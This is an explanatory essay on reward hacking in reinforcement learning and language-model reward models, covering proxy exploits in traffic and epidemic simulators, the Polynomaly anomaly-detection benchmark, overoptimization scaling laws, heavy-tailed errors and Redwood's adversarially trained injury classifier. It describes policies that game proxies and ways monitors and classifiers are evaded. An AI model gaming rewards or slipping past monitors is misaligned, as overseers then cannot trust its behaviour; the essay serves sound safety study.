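The agents worked in four simulators. In one, the agent controls a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers. In the others, it sets the level of social distancing rules during a COVID-19 epidemic, gives insulin to a patient with diabetes, or plays Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies over a river and shoots enemies. Pan and colleagues wrote a true reward for each simulator and nine proxies in all. They trained policies on the proxies alone, varied the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and scored the policies on the true reward.

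| Simulator | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell in larger networks? | Abrupt shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Penalizes health costs too little | No | No |
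| COVID | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalizes shooting | No | No |
| Glucose | Rewards low health risk instead of low cost | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those, it dropped sharply at a certain network size, and the policy's behavior usually changed qualitatively at the same size. Pan and colleagues call these shifts phase transitions.

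The clearest example is a highway with an on-ramp. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Small networks learn to merge the self-driving car into traffic, which slows the other cars a little. Larger networks keep the car stopped on the ramp.

A hypothetical example shows how stopping on the ramp can raise the average speed while making the average trip longer. Suppose there are 20 cars on a 900-meter stretch. If the ramp car merges, all 20 travel at 18 meters per second and take 50 seconds. If it stops, the other 19 travel at 20 meters per second, and the average speed, counting the stopped car, rises to 19. Those 19 drivers each save 5 seconds, but if the driver on the ramp waits ten minutes, the average trip takes about 75 seconds instead of 50.

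In the COVID simulator, the proxy includes infections and the severity of restrictions but leaves out political cost. The larger policy tightened restrictions earlier than the smaller one. This kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but it imposed strict rules while the public could see few signs of an epidemic. Whether that is a failure depends entirely on the weight given to political cost, so this case is less clear-cut than the blocked ramp.

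Training time and action precision mattered as well as network size. In Riverraid, larger networks did not lower the true reward, but longer training on the proxy that undervalued smooth movement eventually did. In traffic, letting the policy choose its acceleration more precisely lowered the true reward and left the proxy reward about the same. But more capable systems don't always exploit their rewards more. *SpecBench* (2026) reports smaller reward-hacking gaps for coding agents that use stronger models.

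Abrupt shifts in behavior are a problem for a monitor trained on the failures of weaker agents, an approach that worked well for DeepMind's humanoid. The small traffic policies merged, so a record of their failures would probably contain few or no examples of a car deliberately blocking the ramp. Random noise in the car's acceleration would make it drive jerkily but would rarely hold it still for a whole run.

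### Proxies that look sound

A developer might try to catch a bad proxy by checking whether it correlates with the true reward. Pan and colleagues calculated this correlation over 30 runs of each policy they checked, very early in training and when the proxy reward was highest. The correlation was usually positive, and it was still high after training, though lower than before. The only negative correlation they found in the four simulators was in the traffic merging task with the average-speed proxy.

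A positive correlation between the two rewards offers little protection against reward hacking because it is measured across runs of one policy, whereas reward hacking is a difference between policies. For example, a severe simulated epidemic lowers both rewards whichever policy is used.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found that average speed and commute times agreed well when the self-driving cars drove like people. They therefore define reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters, and hacking occurs when training on the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy's.

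### Polynomaly: distance from a trusted policy

In real traffic or a real epidemic, developers may rarely observe the true reward. Pan and colleagues built Polynomaly, a benchmark for monitors that don't have access to it. The monitor receives one trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable but not necessarily optimal, and must classify other policies as acceptable or problematic. The trusted policies are small or medium-sized networks. The one for the traffic-merging task with average speed as the proxy reward has a single hidden layer of four units.

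The basic detectors work as follows:

1. Run the unknown policy, five times in traffic or 32 times in the COVID simulator.
2. At every tenth step in traffic, or every step in the COVID simulator, take the state that the unknown policy has reached. Let P be its probabilities for each possible action in that state, and Q the trusted policy's probabilities in the same state.
3. Calculate the distance between P and Q.
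4. Combine the distances into one score for the whole policy, using either their mean or their range (the largest minus the smallest).

The detectors use two measures of distance. If M = ½(P + Q) is the average of the two distributions, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

The Hellinger distance, as Pan and colleagues define it, is

H(P, Q) = ½ ∫ (√dP − √dQ)².

With a finite number of actions, the integral is a sum over actions. Many textbooks use the square root of this quantity. Both measures are zero when the policies act identically. When the policies have no action in common, the first measure is log 2 (about 0.69) and the second is 1.

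The table shows each detector's AUROC for separating problematic policies from acceptable ones.

| Task | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, speed measured near the merge | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, speed instead of commute | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
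| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. Both mean detectors scored close to chance on the blocked ramp, the most striking exploit in the study.

These figures are very uncertain because each task has only 10 to 23 policies. The COVID task has six problematic policies and seven acceptable ones, which makes 42 pairs of one problematic and one acceptable policy. The three detectors put 19, 25 and 37 of those pairs in the right order. Moving a single problematic policy from the bottom of the ranking to the top would raise the AUROC by 17 points.

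The two mean detectors show how fragile the scores are. They differ by 14 points on the COVID task, even though their distance measures are nearly interchangeable. For any pair of distributions, the Jensen-Shannon divergence (with natural logarithms) is between 69% and 100% of this Hellinger distance. The range detector's 88.1% is stronger evidence, since a random ranking of 13 policies would do that well only about 1% of the time, although it is one of the best of 15 results.

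The benchmark also can't measure performance at a low false-positive rate. Two of the tasks have only three acceptable policies, so one false alarm produces a false-positive rate of 33%. One of the researchers assigned the labels by comparing the policies' true rewards. The benchmark leaves out the ambiguous policies, which would presumably have been the hardest to classify.

### Noise at every step and exploits at a few

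Each day, the policy in the COVID simulator can raise the level of restrictions by one, lower it by one or keep it the same. There are five levels, so the policy can go from the loosest to the strictest in four days and then stay there.

Suppose a trusted policy keeps the current level with probability 90% and raises or lowers it with probability 5% each. A noisy copy picks an action uniformly at random 60% of the time and otherwise follows the trusted policy, so every day it keeps the level with probability 56% and raises or lowers it with probability 22% each. An exploiting policy is identical to the trusted one on 196 of 200 days. On the other four days, all of them early, it raises the level with probability 90% and keeps it with probability 5%.

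| Policy | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy copy | 0.078 | 0.080 | 0 |
| Exploiting policy | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.526 |

By either mean, the noisy copy is about eight times as far from the trusted policy as the exploiting one. A developer who tested the monitor on noisy copies might set the alarm threshold at 0.05, which would catch all of them and miss the exploit. The range puts the two policies in the opposite order, because it responds to a few large departures and ignores a constant one. (A real noisy copy would have a range above zero, since a trusted policy is surer of its action in some states than in others.)

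This could be why the range detector did best on the COVID task, where larger policies differed from smaller ones by tightening restrictions early. The scores alone can't confirm this explanation, and the range detector did worse than the mean detectors on three of the four traffic tasks.

Research on adversarial attacks supports the idea that a few steps can decide an outcome. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) describes an attack that disturbs an agent's observations at only a few selected steps. *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that earlier attacks of this kind still needed about 25% of the steps, and proposes a method intended to use fewer.

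Polynomaly's detectors need only a trusted policy and did not learn from failures, random or otherwise. The benchmark therefore gives only indirect evidence about whether a monitor trained on random failures would catch reward hacking. It shows that reward hacking can be hard to detect by measuring only how far a policy departs from the trusted one, and the example above shows how testing on random noise could lead a developer to choose the wrong measure.

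The policies in the benchmark were also not rewarded for avoiding detection. Pan and colleagues point out that if developers add a detector to the training objective, training will optimize the policy against it, so the detector has to withstand adversarial pressure.

### Small departures that add up

A policy can exploit its reward without departing far from the base policy at any step. In Laidlaw and colleagues' version of the glucose simulator, the true reward measures the patient's health and the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin (Pan and colleagues had the roles the other way round). A policy trained on the proxy can give slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step. Its action probabilities stay close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Neither the mean nor the range of the action distances would be large.

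Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare where the policies end up. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time it spends in each combination of state s and action a,

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

where γ, a number below 1, gives later steps less weight. They used the distance between occupancy measures as a penalty during training, not as a monitor, and compared it with a penalty on the distance between action probabilities.

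For glucose, the base policy's true reward was −72.6 (in thousands). Training on the proxy with no penalty lowered it to −599. The best action penalty brought it back only to −73.4, while the best occupancy penalty raised it to −47.6, close to the −43.4 of a policy trained on the true reward. In the epidemic simulator, the best action penalty also produced no real improvement over the base policy. The best occupancy penalty did somewhat better but stayed far below a policy trained on the true reward. Each comparison uses the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a developer who can't observe the true reward couldn't have identified.

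Occupancy is also harder to measure. The usual method trains a second network to distinguish the two policies' states and actions. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) found that this network was undertrained in Laidlaw and colleagues' method, and that the resulting policies still visited situations the reference policy never reached. Training the network more thoroughly reduced those visits considerably. Liu and colleagues found no such visits in the epidemic and glucose simulators, but they warn that the network may have missed rare ones.

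### Telling an exploit from an improvement

Every measure of distance has a further problem, which is that a much better policy may also be far from the trusted one. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested how often this matters in four small grid-based games. They trained a safe policy, a hacking policy and a policy that maximizes the true reward, and scored each by

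observed reward − λ · (distance from the safe policy).

They then asked whether any value of λ would give the truly good policy the highest score of the three. In one game, where a switch makes worthless rocks appear valuable, no value worked in any of ten training runs. In the other three games, the share of runs with a workable value ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the game, the distance measure and how random the policies were.

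Opryshko and colleagues' own method instead evaluates each new experience before the agent learns from it. The method trains one copy of the agent with the experience and another without it, then estimates how well each copy would do by the agent's current standards. The agent discards the experience if including it lowers the estimate. The resulting agents performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward in all four games and in three simulated robot tasks. The method can't reject an exploit that the agent's current standards already favor.

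To learn those standards, the agent needs some experience that contains no hacking. In the robot tasks, random behavior included little enough hacking to serve this purpose. One exploit, for example, required a robot arm to stay in a small region for 15 consecutive frames, which was unlikely to happen through random movement. In the grid games, random exploration quickly found the exploits, so the researchers had to collect the initial data in versions without them. Random behavior can therefore produce reward hacking in some environments and almost never in others.

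People can also judge whether a departure is good or bad. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) ask whether runs of the proxy-trained policy are better than runs of a reference policy, and use the answers to correct the proxy. In the traffic, epidemic, glucose and tomato-watering simulators, policies trained on the corrected proxies outperformed the reference policy. However, the judgments were simulated from the true reward, and real people might not recognize a subtle exploit by watching it.

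Some later detectors have better reported results than Polynomaly's monitors but use more information. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) combined six detectors and tested them on 2,156 expert-labeled episodes from 15 environments. The combination caught 81.7% of hacking episodes, and 78.4% of its alarms were correct. But two of the six compare the proxy with the true reward, and Polynomaly's monitors never receive the true reward. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) follows Pan and colleagues in treating detection as a search for outliers, but applies it to coding agents' runs.

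### Ordinary failures and the failures that training amplifies

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the comparison that Polynomaly leaves out. It tests whether a score that recognizes a robot's ordinary failures also recognizes the failures that training makes more common. The robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and its reward comes from Robometer, a model that judges from camera images whether a robot has succeeded.

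Before this training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of runs and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. In most of the rest, it made little progress. Robometer's score separated successes from all failures with an AUROC of 85.0%, but separated successes from wrong-drawer failures with an AUROC of only 53.9%. The overall figure looks good because it is a weighted average of the figures for the two kinds of failure:

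0.850 ≈ 0.17 · 0.539 + 0.83 · 0.914.

Wrong-drawer runs made up only 17% of the failures, so they had little effect on it.

Training against Robometer raised successes by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training on the simulator's record of completed tasks raised successes by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, a change too small to distinguish from zero. On a physical robot, wrong-drawer failures also rose after training against Robometer, from 8.3% to 24.2% of 120 trials.

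Measuring KL divergence from the starting policy would not have exposed the problem, because the policies trained against Robometer ended about as far away as policies whose rewards did not increase wrong-drawer failures.

However, the starting policy's ordinary runs did give reason to expect more wrong-drawer runs under optimization. According to Korbak and colleagues' formula, a small amount of optimization makes an outcome more common if its average reward is higher than the average over all runs. Robometer gave wrong-drawer runs an average of 0.61 and successes 0.64, compared with 0.32 for all runs, so both should become more common.

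Luo and colleagues turned this into a check that developers can make before training. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube and ignore a similar one, and its starting policy chose between them mainly by position. Each wrong stack therefore replaced a correct one, so the check compared the average rewards of the two outcomes. It predicted a problem in one of three arrangements of the cubes. Training raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69% of runs in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two. The check was correct in all nine studies, including seven where the predictions were made before training.

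The check requires someone to label the wrong-object failures, so the developer must already know what kind of exploit to look for. The starting policy must also produce the failure often enough to estimate its average reward. Wrong-drawer runs were common from the start, but a traffic policy that always merges would produce no blocked ramps to score.

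## Reward models: errors on random samples and errors under optimization

Robometer is an example of a reward model, a network that learns to score behavior as people would. To build one for text, developers usually take a language model and replace its word-predicting output with a single number. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and training adjusts the scores r to fit their choices. The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, puts the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to y₂ at

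1 / (1 + exp(r(y₂) − r(y₁))).

The reward model then serves as the proxy reward, either in best-of-n sampling or in reinforcement learning (RL), which repeatedly adjusts a policy toward higher-scoring behavior. The reward model is also a kind of monitor, because it should give bad outputs low scores. Developers usually test it on held-out pairs of ordinary responses, but optimization uses its scores to select unusual responses.

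### Errors that selection magnifies

Suppose that a response's true quality X follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the reward model reports X + Z, where Z is independent noise with the same distribution. On random responses the average error is zero, and the reward model ranks 75% of random pairs correctly. For normal distributions, the average true quality of responses with score u is

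u · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)),

which here is u/2. The best of 1,000 responses scores about 4.6 on average, so its true quality is about 2.3 and its average error is no longer zero but 2.3. Selection has favored responses with lucky noise. Still, more selection always yields better responses, and the reward model merely overstates by how much.

A rare error of another type can reverse this. Suppose one response in 1,000 is gibberish with a true quality of −2, but the reward model scores it 10. Accuracy on random pairs drops by only about 0.15 percentage points. The table shows the average true quality of the response that best-of-n selects.

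| n | Noise only | Noise and rare gibberish |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | −0.4 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | −2.0 |

As in the earlier two-failure example, the rare failure is already in the random samples. Best-of-n can make an output at most n times as common as it was in those samples, while RL has no such limit. If gibberish makes up 63% of the responses that best-of-n selects at n = 1,000, it must make up at least 0.063% of random ones, and a tester who read 10,000 random responses would probably find several cases.

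Experiments confirm that accuracy on ordinary pairs is a weak guide to policy quality. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that a reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set was related to the quality of the resulting policy, but that policies varied considerably at similar accuracy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied three methods that train a policy directly on people's comparisons, so that the policy's own probabilities imply a reward. For two of the methods, the accuracy of the implied reward had little or no correlation with the quality of the policy's summaries. For the third, the correlation was weak and disappeared among models of the same size.

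### A reward model in place of people

Measuring how true quality changes under optimization takes far more human judgments than researchers can usually afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

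The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d = √KL, where KL is the divergence from the starting policy, these curves fit the gain in gold score:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes the initial benefit of optimization, and β describes how quickly that benefit shrinks. Both depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

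For best-of-n, they calculated KL with the usual upper bound, log n − (n−1)/n. At n = 1,000 this gives 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91 nats, so d = √5.91 = 2.43. With made-up coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, or about 1,400 samples, with a gain of 1.25. The gain falls to 1.16 at n = 60,000 and reaches zero at about 200 billion samples. Best-of-n moves the policy so slowly that a developer may never see the gold score collapse.

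RL used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so a given KL does not represent the same amount of optimization in both methods. The two looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score. A KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

One of their prompts asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Of 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Of 100 answers, it was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. But of 30,000 answers, it was one about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. The smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

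Gao and colleagues argue that independent noise like that in the first example can't explain the falling gold score, which they attribute mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. On this view, failures under strong optimization have a different cause from most errors on random pairs. The evidence is indirect because they inferred the cause from the shape of the curves and did not sort the failures by type.

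Larger proxies and more training data both slowed the decline. In a comparison of only two policy sizes, the larger policy gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold score and found that the RL curve also fit the direct training methods, though a curve of the best-of-n form fit about as well. Some of their models performed best after seeing only a quarter of the training data. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports the same rise and fall across alignment methods and model sizes.

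The gold model is a simplified substitute for human labelers. It always gives the same response the same score, and it shares an architecture with the proxies, so they may share some errors. The experiment also leaves out any difference between what labelers choose and what people want.

### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of training data but found no clean rule for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. In their simplified model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all responses suits any given prompt. If developers collect M comparisons and allow a KL of at most K, the gain in true reward can't exceed

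σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The formula has two limits because the achievable reward depends on both how many responses the policy can choose from and how many the comparisons provide information about. The best of m normally distributed rewards is, on average, at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean. A divergence of K nats lets a policy choose from roughly e^K responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and they provide no information about the others. The bound therefore uses the smaller of e^K and 2pM as m.

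The earlier curves treat the reward model as given, whereas the new law shows how its training data limits what a developer can achieve. It keeps the growth with √K at low divergence but adds a ceiling that rises extremely slowly as comparisons are added. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only 37%. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow with log(pM), since a larger K risks selecting for the proxy's errors.

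They tested the effect of M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score across best-of-n runs with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A line in log M explained 99.0%, and statistical tests distinguished it from √log M only for the larger proxies. The law also fit reasonably well when they added noise that changed a third of the labels.

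These tests check the height of the peak but not the recommended budget for K. The law also doesn't describe how fast true reward falls past the peak, so it supplements the 2022 curves rather than replacing them. The experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of existing samples, and did not train any policies with RL.

### Light tails and heavy tails

Limiting a policy's KL divergence from its starting policy is meant to keep it where the reward model is reliable. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether this works can depend on how often the reward model makes extremely large errors. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error.

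A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−at) with a > 0. Otherwise it is light-tailed. If the starting policy's proxy reward is heavy-tailed, then for any target and any KL limit above zero, some policy has an average proxy reward above the target and a KL below the limit. When the errors cause the heavy tail and the true value is light-tailed, such a policy can have no more true value than the starting policy. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

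A policy can raise its average reward by very occasionally producing an output with an enormous score. If a fraction 10/t of its outputs score above t, they add about 10 or more to the average. The table shows the KL divergence this requires when the starting policy scores above t with probability t⁻³ (a heavy tail) or e⁻ᵗ (a light tail).

| Threshold t | Share of outputs above t | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
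|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can reach higher scores at ever lower KL. In the last row, it behaves normally in 99,999 of 100,000 outputs, so its true value barely changes. Random testing would seldom catch the exploit, and the same is true of a monitor that averages the distance from a trusted policy, as Polynomaly's mean detectors do.

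By contrast, if V and X are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the true value without limit. Kwa and colleagues prove similar results for a policy that picks at random among outputs scoring above a threshold, so the difference between heavy and light tails isn't specific to the KL penalty. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes related theory in which heavier-tailed errors can make further optimization useless or harmful.

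The result about heavy tails and KL doesn't require V and X to be independent. The encouraging result does, and so do both results about thresholds. It isn't enough for the error to average zero at every level of true value. In a counterexample from the paper, V is normal with standard deviation 1. The proxy is exact for very good and very bad outputs, but for those with V between −1 and 1 it adds normal noise with a larger spread. A very high score then almost always comes from noise on a mediocre output, and the true value of the selected outputs levels off however high the threshold. (The paper puts the limit at 0. It should be 1, because a mediocre output near the top of the range needs less luck to pass.)

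The theorem about heavy tails also shows that bad policies exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues note that other policies can achieve high proxy reward too.

### What the tails of real reward models look like

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and another, Starling, with 7 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts from a chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous.

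They also ran a gradient-guided search for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's texts. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 nats and gain about 0.02 in average reward. Best-of-n sampling with n of about 1.7 million would have the same KL. The exploits this search found were too improbable and too poorly rewarded to cause catastrophic Goodhart, though a stronger search might find others.

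These light tails seem to conflict with the falling gold scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that error and true value are not independent, since the features that earn undeserved reward may also make a response worse. They also measured the whole reward rather than the error alone, which nobody can isolate without knowing the true value.

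Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that common open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They gave one a heavier tail by raising the absolute value of each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and keeping its sign. This doesn't change how responses are ranked, so a test of pairwise accuracy can't detect it, and best-of-n would choose the same responses. But when they trained a policy on the modified scores using RL with a KL penalty, the gold score rose and then collapsed.

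In a second experiment, a policy was trained to search for token sequences that exploit an unmodified reward model. Such sequences can be nonsense and still earn high scores. With a KL penalty, the policy's rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and a separate reward model's score rose and then fell. The tail of a reward distribution therefore depends on which policy produces the outputs, and what the search found was hard to predict from ordinary samples.

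Zhang and colleagues replaced KL with Rényi divergence, which penalizes a policy more heavily than KL does for making a few outputs far more common. The separate model's score then rose and leveled off in both experiments. They also prove that best-of-n avoids the severe form of catastrophic Goodhart for a broad family of heavy-tailed rewards. If the chance of a reward above t falls roughly like exp(−t^θ), the average reward grows no faster than about (log n)^(1/θ).

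### Training on behavior with high predicted reward

If optimization exposes errors that random samples miss, developers could label the optimized outputs and train the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues used their RL curve to calculate what repeated retraining might achieve. Splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add β · d · log k to the final gold score. Going from one round to two would add 0.69βd, and going from two to four would add the same amount again. The calculation, which they did not test, assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up.

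Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, did train reward models on optimized examples. Their method, ReQueST, uses a model of the environment to invent behavior and asks a user to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe. It searches for four kinds of behavior:

- behavior with the highest predicted reward, to expose undeserved high scores
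- behavior with the lowest predicted reward, to collect unsafe examples
- behavior on which several copies of the reward model disagree most
- behavior least like the examples already labeled

In the main experiment, an agent moves around a square map that contains a goal and a trap. It starts in the corner far from the trap during training and in the corner near the trap during testing. A program that knows the true rewards simulates the user. Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two baselines that collected behavior by acting in the training environment. One ran a policy that maximized the current reward model's predictions, and the other chose actions uniformly at random.

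ReQueST reduced the false-positive rate, here the share of neutral or unsafe states that the reward model classified as good, to a low level, clearly below both baselines, though the paper shows the rates only as curves. ReQueST's reward model recognized every unsafe state, while the baselines' models recognized none. In the test, agents trained with the baselines failed 75% of the time, while ReQueST's agent never entered the trap.

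The labeled examples show one way optimized queries can help. The first demonstrations led up and to the right toward the goal, and the reward model wrongly assigned even higher reward to continuing past it. ReQueST's first reward-maximizing queries went to the far corner beyond the goal, where the user labeled them neutral. The baselines' reward models kept this error.

However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of maximizing predicted reward. ReQueST used all four kinds of query in the false-positive test and could query any point on the map, while the baselines received labels only for places their policies visited. One baseline also maximized predicted reward and still failed. Access to the trap region may have mattered more than the choice of what to maximize.

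Two more tests partly separate these factors, although they measured overall accuracy on the map, not false positives. When Reddy and colleagues left out the reward-maximizing queries and kept the other three kinds, accuracy did not fall. It fell only when they left out the queries about disagreement. When they drew random positions from the whole map, the reward model learned more slowly than with ReQueST, but the gap was smaller than for the baselines confined to the training environment.

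In a car-racing game, by contrast, leaving out the reward-minimizing queries hurt most, because the car rarely left the road unless the search targeted such cases. Restricting searches to realistic behavior also worked best in this game, whereas the map task required queries that the agent could not have reached in a single step.

ReQueST's advantage on the map also depended on the agent starting in a different place in testing than in training. When it started in the same corner in both, the baselines did as well or better. A monitor trained on behavior found by search may therefore improve little in situations it already covers, and a developer who tests it only in those situations could wrongly conclude that the search was useless.

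## Text models: random sampling and deliberate search for rare harmful outputs

ReQueST searched for informative behavior in small simulated worlds. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tried a similar approach on text, where failures are more varied and people have to judge each one. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) reports how often Redwood's monitor failed on random samples and how long people needed to make it fail on purpose.

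### A filter for injuries in stories

A language model read three sentences from a fan fiction story and wrote a fourth. A classifier then estimated the probability that the fourth sentence introduced a physical injury, and the system discarded any sentence that scored above a threshold. The classifier was a monitor, and it failed whenever it passed a sentence that introduced an injury.

The baseline classifier learned from about 166,000 labeled snippets (three sentences plus a continuation), a tenth of which contained injuries. Redwood then collected failures in three rounds and retrained the classifier after each one:

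1. Contractors wrote snippets in which they tried to hide an injury from the classifier.
2. A language model paraphrased the contractors' snippets, and Redwood kept the paraphrases that the classifier still accepted.
3. Contractors rewrote snippets with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements.

For the final tests, Redwood set the threshold near 0.2%, so low that the classifier rejected about a quarter of harmless random snippets. Readers still liked the filtered continuations about as much as unfiltered ones.

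| | Baseline classifier | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in random samples | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Average time to find a new failure, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a new failure, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

The baseline classifier was not trained on failures found by deliberate search. It caught 99.9% of the injuries in random snippets, yet a contractor without any tool could get one past it in about 20 minutes. The sample of 100,033 random snippets contained 2,447 injuries, so a tester reading random snippets would have to read about 50,000 to find one miss. At ten seconds each, that would take about 140 hours.

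However, the two tests cover different parts of the failure set. The random sample contained only sentences that the language model wrote, while contractors could write both the story and its continuation, including sentences the model would almost never produce.

### What the doubling means

Retraining on failures found by search doubled the search time but left the number of random misses unchanged at two. The random test was too small to show that retraining has no effect on random failures. Two observed misses are consistent with a true average of 0.2 to 7 per sample of this size. Redwood would have needed about 2.3 million labeled snippets for each classifier to have an 80% chance of detecting a halved failure rate.

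Researchers also disagreed about how much to conclude from the longer search times. Ziegler and colleagues saw evidence of real improvement. The final classifier caught most of the examples that contractors had found against earlier versions, while examples that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones. Retraining had therefore removed some failures without creating many new ones. The remaining failures also seemed somewhat milder, but this was based on one researcher's ratings of ten snippets per classifier.

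Four months later Ziegler, posting as dmz, gave a less favorable account in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022). Using the rewriting tool, a colleague had taken only about 40 minutes to write a graphic description of a death that the classifier rated 0.1% likely to describe an injury. Ziegler suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier recognizing telltale signs of the contractors' examples. Many contractors had reused a few simple tactics, and Redwood had updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted examples.

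The classifier had also learned little from those examples. At a 50% threshold, it accepted more than 99% of the held-out rewrites, although people had labeled most of them injurious. It may therefore have done better at the 0.2% threshold only because it gave slightly higher scores to text that looked like a contractor's rewrite.

In the comments on dmz's post, Quintin Pope reported that GPT-3, a larger language model, recognized the violence in the graphic example when he asked it to reason step by step. Nate Thomas of Redwood replied that this was unsurprising because the search had targeted a different model. He thought the relevant question was how easily the same tools could find a failure in GPT-3. The Go experiments support his point, since updated versions of KataGo handled previously found attacks well but then lost to new ones.

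How much it matters to double the time needed to find a failure depends on how much effort an attacker can spend. At 26 minutes per failure, one person can still find about 18 in a working day. Developers would need to double the time about 13 times to raise it from 13 minutes to a working year.

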